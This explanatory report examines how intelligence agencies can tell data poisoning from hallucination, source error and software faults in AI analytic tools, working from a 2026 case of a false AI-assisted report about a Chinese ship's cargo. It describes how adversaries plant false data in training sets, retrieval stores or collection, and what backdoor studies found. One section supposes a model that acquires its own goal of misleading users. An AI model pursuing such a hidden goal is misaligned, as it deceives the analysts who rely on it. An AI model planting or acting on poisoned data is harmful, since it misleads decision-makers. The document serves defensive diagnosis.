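# Telling data poisoning from ordinary model error in intelligence analysis tools

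## What can cause a misleading output

Intelligence agencies use AI tools to search, summarise and combine the reporting they collect, and the tools sometimes give false answers. One possible cause is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately places false or manipulated data where an AI model will train on it or a tool will fetch it. Other causes are more ordinary. A source can make an honest mistake, a model can make up a detail, and the software that carries records from source to model can garble them. An agency that has acted on a false answer, or nearly done so, has to work out the cause before it can fix the problem.

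### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The story became public in September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on the accounts of four anonymous sources.

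The operation was well under way before anyone doubted the report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which two sources said that armed service members were preparing to board, and one of them and another source said that military planes were in the air. Officials then looked harder at the report, found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

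Only the outline of how the analyst made the report is public, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling. The analyst worked at Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's special forces, and started from reporting by the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest (the list of goods aboard). The analyst gave this material to a chatbot, which combined open-source (publicly available) information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from classified government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. On this account, the second use of AI added no evidence but put the chatbot's answer into the kind of document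 that, as Ynet points out, commanders are used to trusting.

The retellings disagree about who combined the secret and public material. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and Ynet report that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed both kinds to the chatbot. If the analyst picked the records, the error could have begun with a poor choice, but if the software picked them, its search is also a possible source of the error.

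CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unknown, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that the ship's name and the exact date are unknown too. CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions.

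No published account gives the records that the chatbot had before it, so an outsider cannot tell whether it invented the nuclear components or repeated a bad record. Press coverage mostly calls the error a hallucination, but three senior Democratic senators who asked for investigations were rightly more cautious. In a letter quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination". Perfil writes that officials found inconsistencies when they went back to the original data, which would suggest that the chatbot introduced the error, but it is retelling CNN's story and names no source of its own for that detail.

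### The path of a record through an analytic tool

An analytic tool is the whole AI system that an analyst uses: the model, its instructions, the software that fetches documents for it, the data feeds and the output format. The chatbot is only the visible part. A cargo manifest passes through many parts of this system before it ends up in a finished report, and something can go wrong at any point.

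First, an agency collects the record by intercepting a message with the manifest attached, buying a shipping database, or copying a port's public web page. Ideally, the record arrives with its provenance, which documents its origin and every change made to it since.

Next, software prepares the record for storage. It turns a scanned page into text, translates it if necessary, cuts it into passages, labels them with details such as the ship's registration number, and files them in a database. Each of these steps can make the stored version differ from the original manifest.

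When an analyst asks a question, the tool searches the store for the passages that best match it and places them in the model's input, a step called retrieval. A passage can match well and still be false. For example, a forged manifest that names the right ship matches as well as a genuine one.

The model then writes an answer. In most current tools it is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict what words come next. The instructions, question and retrieved records it receives for one answer make up its context. The model can draw on both its context and what it learned in training, and the answer does not by itself show which sentences rest on retrieved records and which on training.

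That answer becomes a draft. The analyst edits it, may run it through AI again, as the analyst in the ship case did, and passes it to a reviewer or straight to its readers. Daniel Suitor works for Legion Intelligence, a company that helps agencies adopt AI. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, he lists what should accompany the work at every hand-off, including the customer's original question, the origin and known limitations of each source, the evidence for and against the judgement, and a record of what the AI proposed and the analyst accepted or rejected. He has a product to promote, but he describes a real weakness. An analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI tool knows what was left out, but the model never receives it and the reviewer doesn't know it is missing.

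Intelligence agencies now use AI tools daily. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, the CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions about it through a chatbot, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, uses software to identify speakers and translate intercepts in more than 90 languages. The NSA wants more help from AI, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The CIA has gone furthest in taking people out of the process. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024. The Pentagon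 has opened its GenAI.mil platform to service members, though it is unclear from The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* whether the ship analyst in that case used it. The US military also uses the Maven Smart System to find and select targets. The system takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

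Each feed is another place where a false record can enter. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent safety standards, and that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it.

### Five ways to the same sentence

Suppose a freighter called the *Corvina* is taking cream separators to a dairy. An analyst asks an analytic tool what the ship is carrying, and the tool answers, "The *Corvina* is carrying parts for uranium centrifuges." The tool could have produced this false answer in five ways.

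An adversary who wants American sailors to board an innocent ship could poison a tool's data by putting a forged cargo list on a public shipping site that the tool copies into its store. Retrieval would then find the list and the model would report its contents, with every part of the tool working as its builders intended. An adversary can also poison the model earlier, by getting false text into the documents on which developers train it, so that the falsehood becomes part of the model itself. Poisoned training data can also create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, such as the name of one shipowner. The accounts of the Chinese ship contain no allegation of poisoning, but the chatbot drew partly on open-source material, which outsiders can add to.

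An honest source error is a false record that nobody falsified on purpose. For example, a port clerk chooses the wrong line from a list of goods codes, the port publishes the manifest, and the tool repeats the error. Within the tool, this can look exactly like a forgery, because in both cases the model accurately repeats a false claim from a record in its context. The difference is whether someone outside the system intended to deceive, and inspecting the model will not reveal that.

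A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces without support in the data it was given. Here the stored manifest lists only "separators, 40 crates". The analyst's question mentioned enrichment, and separators are used in nuclear engineering as well as in dairies, so the model writes a claim that fits the question but appears in no record. Journalists often use the word more loosely. Ynet defines it as AI output that "sounds credible but is false", and by that definition a model that accurately repeated a forged manifest would also be hallucinating. So when a source tells a reporter that a chatbot hallucinated, the source may have established only that the answer was wrong.

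A pipeline fault is a change, loss or mix-up of data between source and model, caused by a bug or an intruder. Suppose an analyst asks about a ship called *Corvina*, and another ship of the same name is carrying centrifuge parts. If the storage software files the second ship's manifest under the first ship's registration number, the model will give the wrong answer even though both source documents are true and it correctly reports the data it received. A fault of this kind seems to have occurred before a missile strike on an Iranian school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that an analyst's note had been missed and that systems did not exchange data.

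The remaining cause is an own objective, a goal the model acquired in training that leads it to mislead its users. For example, reviewers might give high marks during training to answers that raised an alarm, and the model might end up with a goal of producing reports that people act on. Given a correct and complete manifest listing cream separators for a dairy, it might then report centrifuge parts because that answer serves the goal. A model that had misread the manifest would produce the same words, so this cause is hard to establish from any single answer. No public information about the Chinese ship points to this cause.

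### Causes that overlap

More than one of the five causes can be present at once. An adversary who gets enough slanted text into a model's training data may give the model a lasting goal, such as steering its readers towards suspicion of one country's shipping. This is a case of both data poisoning and a model with its own objective. Deleting every planted document afterwards does not change the trained model, so the goal remains.

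Missing data can also lead a model to hallucinate. If the storage software drops the second page of the *Corvina*'s manifest, the model receives only the front page, which lists the owner and the route but no goods. A cautious model will report the cargo as unknown, but a less cautious one will make one up. The false sentence then has two causes, the pipeline fault that removed the fact and the hallucination that replaced it. Suitor's analyst, who pasted in only part of a report, creates the same kind of gap by hand.

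If an intruder breaks into the store and rewrites a manifest, the attack fits two definitions, because it changes data between source and model and deliberately places false data where the tool will retrieve it. Whichever label the agency uses, it has to remove the false record and shut the intruder out.

An error can also change type as it spreads. Once a report containing a hallucination enters an agency's database, the next tool may retrieve it as an official document stating the false claim. The cause of that tool's misleading output is then an honest source error. The report on the Chinese ship circulated across the US military before anyone corrected it, and it is unclear from public accounts whether every copy has since been withdrawn or marked as false.

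### What each cause calls for

An agency that names the wrong cause will usually apply a remedy that does nothing, and sometimes one that does damage.

| Cause | Remedy | What a mistaken remedy does |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Remove the planted records from the store and the training data, look for others from the same origin, and replace or retrain any model that trained on them | Retraining the model while the planted records stay in the store lets the tool retrieve them at the next question |
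| Honest source error | Correct the record, tell whoever issued it, and recheck earlier answers that used it | Treating the source as hostile loses a good source and starts a hunt for an adversary who does not exist |
| Hallucination | Require a supporting passage for each claim, have a person check it, and change the model or its instructions if the errors persist | Purging the sources throws away good reporting and leaves the model more gaps to fill |
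| Pipeline fault | Repair the software or shut out the intruder, then restore the records from the originals | Changing the model hands the same garbled records to its successor |
| Own objective | Take the model out of use and find what in its training produced the goal | Supplying better records changes nothing, because the model already had correct ones |

A safeguard can help against one cause of misleading output and mislead reviewers about another. For example, a rule might require every claim in a draft to cite a passage in a stored record. This works well against hallucination, because an invented cargo has no passage to cite. But if the store contains a forged manifest, the false claim passes with a citation, which gives the reviewer more reason to believe it. In the ship case, this rule would have stopped the report only if the chatbot had made up the nuclear components.

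A wrong diagnosis also has political consequences. If an agency mistakes a clerk's error for deception by a foreign state, it may accuse that state or retaliate against it. If it mistakes deception for a software error, it corrects one answer and leaves the adversary free to plant another false record. To tell which occurred, investigators need at least a log of what the model received when it wrote the answer.

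The senators' letter uses "spurious outputs" for two kinds of failure that need different remedies. Besides the case of the ship, it cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. Newer maps might have helped at Minab, but they would not have stopped a chatbot from inventing a cargo.

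## False data planted in the sources

An adversary who wants an analytic tool to report centrifuge parts aboard the *Corvina* can plant the falsehood in the model's training text, in the data the tool searches, or in what the agency's collectors gather, using a forged paper or a false radio signal. The choice determines how much the adversary has to control, how long the false answers continue, and where an investigator should look for evidence.

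### Three points of entry

An adversary can plant a falsehood in training data without access to the developer. Large language models first learn from vast collections of web pages, a stage called pretraining, and anyone can publish on the web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, which investigates disinformation for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. But developers choose which pages to use and discard most of them as low quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process for text that outsiders add to other people's websites. Text added to any one page had well under a 1% chance of surviving, but across the whole archive, enough survived to affect more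 documents than Wikipedia contributes to the training set examined. An adversary can therefore get a falsehood into a training set, but cannot choose which model will learn it or when.

The falsehood then lasts as long as the model stays in use, although later training can weaken it. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company, such as a carmaker, over a rival. The highest dose moved the models' preferences by about 20 percentage points. The researchers then used clean data for instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. But the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to the much bigger models that agencies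 use.

When a false claim comes from poisoned training data, no record in the model's context supports it, so the log of that answer looks just like the log of a hallucination. The planted text is in the developer's training data, which an agency that bought a ready-made model probably does not have.

Poisoning the store that a tool retrieves from is more precise than poisoning its training data. The adversary needs to control a document that the tool will copy into the store and that matches the analyst's question. The document can target one ship in one week. The false answers start when retrieval first finds the document and stop when someone removes it, though reports that already repeat the claim will keep circulating. DFRLab points out that an operator can block an offending website when the tool answers, but a model that learned a falsehood in training needs a full and very expensive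 retraining. Poisoning the store also leaves better evidence, because the planted record is still there with whatever provenance came with it, and investigators can use a log of the context to prove that the model received it.

Deceiving intelligence collectors is much older than AI. An adversary may let an agent photograph a forged manifest, broadcast another ship's name by radio, or talk about centrifuges on a telephone line that the agency is known to intercept. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco note that AI now makes synthetic imagery and forged documents available at scale. The adversary has to control something that the agency's collectors watch, which is usually harder than publishing a web page, but the false record then arrives with the authority of the agency's own collection. The record's effect lasts until the agency stops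 believing the source. Deleting the record from the analytic tool is not enough, because other databases hold it and people remember it.

In this case the tool worked correctly, so its logs show nothing wrong. A simple test is to give the original intercept or document to an analyst who has not seen the tool's answer. If that analyst also concludes that the *Corvina* is carrying centrifuge parts, the fault probably lies in the record. The test does not distinguish deception from an honest error in the source, since an analyst would believe either one.

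### How many documents it takes

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that to poison a model, an adversary had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which for the largest models would mean an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text.

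The planted behaviour was a harmless backdoor. Each planted document contained ordinary text, a cue phrase and random words, to teach a model to write gibberish after the cue and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the cue. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and every model trained on 250 or more planted documents showed a rise above 200. Models trained on only 100 did not acquire the backdoor.

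The number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smaller model sizes made little difference. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, where the planted behaviour was to obey harmful requests after a cue.

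Many accounts of the study overstate its findings. Davies and Gal (2025) wrote in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a post about their own joint work, that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", and TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* repeated the point. The experiments support this only up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic itself writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. DFRLab calls models with 13 billion parameters "very large", but its own tests used a model with 405 billion, about 31 times as many.

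The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. The researchers did not test whether poisoning could make a model fit a false claim about the *Corvina* smoothly into an otherwise good answer. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, in which the cue made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

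An investigator cannot rule out poisoning just because planted documents would be a tiny fraction of a model's training data.

### Planted facts that cause other errors

Ordinary false text can affect a model without the cue that a backdoor needs. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how models use facts after training on false statements about them. They continued training eight existing models, with between 0.5 billion and 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 statements about the capital of each chosen country. They trained one copy of each model on true statements and another on false ones, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. The two copies otherwise had the same training, so a difference between them should come from the false statements. They also trained another copy on true statements from a different random starting point, to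 measure how much two copies trained on true statements differ by chance.

When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the planted capital in 95.8% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers then tested whether the models would use the planted fact in a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one, but the model cannot see it. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, and it can recover from any single wrong answer. Because the rule is fixed, a different pick can only come from different answers.

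| Model | Correct picks after true statements | Correct picks after false statements | Loss in accuracy (points) | Rise in picks of the planted capital (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56.5% | 34.4% | 22.1 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.7% | 85.1% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.4% | 87.6% | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.7% | 79.2% | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8% | 88.4% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
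| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1% | 61.7% | 26.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.4% | 96.1% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 84.2% | 78.9% | 5.3 | 3.8 |

All eight models lost between 3.3 and 26.4 points of accuracy. In most of them, accuracy fell by more than picks of the planted capital rose, so some of the new errors were cities that nobody had planted. These errors made up about 16 of the 26 points Gemma lost. They occur because a poisoned model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, and a third city, such as Rome, can fit that mix of answers better than either.

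An investigator who looked only for Berlin would find a few cases among scattered, apparently unrelated mistakes, and might conclude that the model was just unreliable. Similarly, a model that had learned a false owner for the *Corvina* could also get its home port wrong, even though no planted document mentions the port.

The effect is clear in Gemma, the smallest Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the other five models, the average loss was smaller than the standard deviation across the five poisoned runs, and the main evidence for an effect is that the losses are all in the same direction.

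A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't rule out poisoning. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the dose of false data, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases included 26 of the 63 boards on which poisoning changed a correct pick into the planted one. Two truthful copies of the model differed in this way on only three boards on average.

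A second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various offences related to the fires, and charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. A model trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the planted figure of 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, so searching the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false ones.

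The damage can also remain after a model is corrected. In one test on a single model, Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned copies on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, these copies then picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while clean copies with the same extra training scored 88.4%. Corrected copies scored 82.7% where the original false statements had appeared beside true ones instead of replacing them. An agency that corrects a poisoned model and checks it only with direct questions could put it back into service too soon.

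A general decline in a model's abilities is weak evidence of poisoning. One poisoned model scored 4.39 points lower on a standard test of 14,042 exam questions than it had before the extra training, but only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on true statements, so almost all the loss came from the extra training itself. An investigator who sees a model get worse after an update needs a similar comparison before suspecting an adversary.

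These experiments gave the poisoner big advantages, because the researchers controlled the training and repeated each false capital a thousand times. An outsider trying to poison a commercial model can't be sure of doing either. Still, the results show what successful poisoning could look like, and that it doesn't have to look like one falsehood repeated word for word.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

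Outside the laboratory, the main suspected case of poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper. The sites gather stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). One reason people suspect the network is meant for machines is that its sites have few human readers. One of them drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

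NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. They attributed this to a deliberate strategy of flooding search results and web crawlers, with 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They argued instead that chatbots cite Pravda pages when reliable sources have published little or nothing on a subject, a gap known as a data void.

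| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each put in an innocent, a leading and a malign way | 13 yes-or-no questions, 5 of them from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Use of Pravda pages | 7 of the 10 chatbots cited at least one | 8% of answers cited one, and 1% used one to support a false claim |

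The two rates measure different things. According to UNITED24 Media, NewsGuard asked its questions in three ways, including as a user who wants the false story, which should produce more false answers than asking neutrally. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard published neither its full questions nor its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation. If this is right, the 33% overestimates how often chatbots mislead people.

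The lower figure also depends on the questions asked. Three of the 13 concerned famous claims that the mainstream press had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers to these cited Pravda. Without those three, the share of answers citing Pravda rises from 8% to about 11%. So neither study shows how often chatbots generally repeat Russian falsehoods.

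In the Harvard study, the 34 answers that cited Pravda came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched stories on the network's sites, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If planted text had changed how the models answer questions about the war in general, we would expect citations on broad questions too. This pattern is good evidence that gaps in coverage let Pravda pages into answers.

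Alyukov and colleagues have weaker evidence about what caused the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood relied on a Pravda link, and about two-thirds of the 21 came from Google's Gemini, which never cited the network. Those falsehoods may have come from other sources, from training or from hallucination. The researchers say they cannot fully rule out hallucination, but they think it unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none invented web addresses.

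The two explanations are compatible, because a data void explains why a search finds a Pravda page but not why somebody published it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and does not concentrate on neglected subjects. That is evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them.

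Several tests could settle what causes the false answers. Chatbot companies could release logs of the pages their models received for each answer. Someone could repeat the questions with the Pravda sites blocked. If the false answers disappeared, the network's pages were causing them. If they stayed, the chatbots were getting the stories elsewhere, perhaps from the Russian outlets the network copies. Asking again with web search turned off would show whether a model had learned the stories in training.

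DFRLab has begun to examine whether AI models were trained on the Pravda network's articles. It found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It could not test whether models had memorised them, because the training data of the only suitable open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. Tests on older propaganda gave mixed results. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A page's presence in the archive therefore does not prove that a model learned from it,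 and DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is better supported for RT than for Pravda.

Newer models' training data may include the Pravda material, and repeating the test on one of them would provide the most direct evidence available. Meanwhile, the problem has continued in retrieval. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, that researchers had again found mainstream chatbots citing such sources.

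The data-void explanation is not reassuring for intelligence work because analysts, unlike most of the public, often ask about things that hardly anyone has written about. If an analyst asks about the cargo of one freighter on one voyage, a single planted page may be all that retrieval finds.

### Evidence that states want to do this

Governments have an obvious motive to corrupt each other's data. Bresnick and Probasco write that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that support military decisions, and they expect adversaries to attack bases, ships and the data behind these systems. They also warn that a service that only means to fool an opponent's targeting system could cause civilian harm, economic losses and escalation. These are forecasts. The two mention the Chinese ship as an example of the danger of mixing intelligence with open sources, not as a case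 of poisoning.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, has made the most explicit public statement of intent. Sadeghi and Blachez quote him telling a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that the idea has reached people close to the Russian government, but not that the government ordered the Pravda network to pursue it or that the network succeeded.

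Researchers also differ on how sure they are of the network's purpose. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation and coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, wrote of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. DFRLab calls the intent almost certain, and NewsGuard says it has confirmed it. All three rely largely on the fact that the network publishes enormous amounts of text that few people read. This fits an attempt to reach AI systems, but it would also fit a contractor paid by the article.

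Some false stories meant to deceive people also reach AI tools. One example, described in Lawfare, is Storm-1516, a disinformation operation whose stories pass through so many outlets that they eventually appear in search results. An analytic tool that repeats one of these stories has picked up a deliberate lie, but the lie may not have been aimed at the tool. The agency should still remove the record, but it should not conclude from it that an adversary knows how the tool works.

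Chinese state media text has got into an American model, Llama, apparently without anyone having planned it. In 2024 Google's threat researchers identified Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. DFRLab found many of the group's sites in Common Crawl, but the stored pages it checked were empty because the sites load their text in a way that the archive's software cannot read. Anyone trying to poison training data would probably have avoided this mistake. Press releases on the same network loaded normally, and Llama reproduced one of them, an advertisement for a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War, almost word for word.

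## Hallucination and the tests for it

A tool can give a false answer about the *Corvina* even when nobody has planted anything and every record is sound. To test for this kind of error, investigators can ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answers vary, or remove the retrieved records and see whether the answer changes. Both tests help narrow down the cause of a false claim, but neither can show that a claim is true.

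### Why models make things up

In pretraining, a language model learns to write text that resembles its training text, and a false sentence can resemble that text as closely as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained this way will produce some falsehoods even if every document it learned from is true. They compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. A language model can be used for this sorting: if it rates a statement as likely, the statement is classed as valid. If there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its rate of false statements will be at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

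Models have the most trouble telling true from false when the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate that a model fresh from pretraining will have an error rate on such facts at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The cargo of one freighter on one voyage is the same sort of fact, and most voyages will not be in the training data at all.

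Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use this right-or-wrong scoring. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a 90% threshold, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

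Retrieval reduces hallucination because the model can copy a fact it never learned, but the model still guesses when the search finds nothing useful.

### Contradictions and additions

When a tool answers from records, it can contradict them or add claims they don't contain. It contradicts a manifest that lists 40 crates if it reports 400. If the manifest lists only "separators" and the tool says they are for enriching uranium, it has added a claim.

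An investigator can prove a contradiction with one record, but to prove that the model added a claim, they have to read the entire context and find no support for it. An added claim can happen to be true, because the records are incomplete. Even then, the tool still needs attention.

A model can contradict its prompt even on a simple point. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. Models process text in pieces of several letters and can miscount the letters inside one. A related model that reasons step by step before answering spelled the word out and counted correctly.

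How often models hallucinate when given documents depends on the model and on who measures it. The company Vectara ranks models with FaithJudge, an AI judge guided by human-labelled examples of hallucinations. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from 6.26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 11.94%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced most of them. Vectara also has a harder ranking based on articles it does not publish, so newer models' scores there cannot be compared with these. All such rates include the judge's mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the paper behind FaithJudge, warns that automatic detectors and AI judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

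CodingFleet, an AI vendor, reports on its blog a much higher hallucination rate, 86%, for OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The model's accuracy was 57%, so the 86% is presumably the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If so, it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%. The test covers answers from memory, so it is a poor guide to how the model handles a manifest.

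### Asking the same question many times

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this into a now-standard test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), building on a version three of them published in 2023. The test is meant to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the software uses.

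To apply the test to the *Corvina*, an investigator takes the context from the log and runs the model on it ten times. The context has to stay the same, because if the tool searches again each time, it may fetch different records, and the answers may differ for that reason alone. The investigator also has to leave some randomness in the model's choice of words, which a setting called temperature controls. At a temperature close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, even if it is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues set it to 1.

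Next, the investigator sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that a second model can make. "The cargo is dairy separators" and "The ship is carrying separators for a dairy" belong together. The last step is to calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the answers in one group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Suppose six answers say centrifuge parts, three say dairy equipment and one says oil-cleaning equipment. Then H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, p is 1, so ln p and the entropy are both 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30.

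The figure would still be 0.90 if six answers said dairy equipment and three said centrifuge parts, because entropy does not depend on which answer is right. Ten runs can also miss the original error, and there is a 60% chance that they will if the model makes the false claim 5% of the time. So an investigator should check whether the answer that misled the analyst appears in any group, and run the model more times if it does not.

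Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic problems. They used six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ten answers per question. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

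| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

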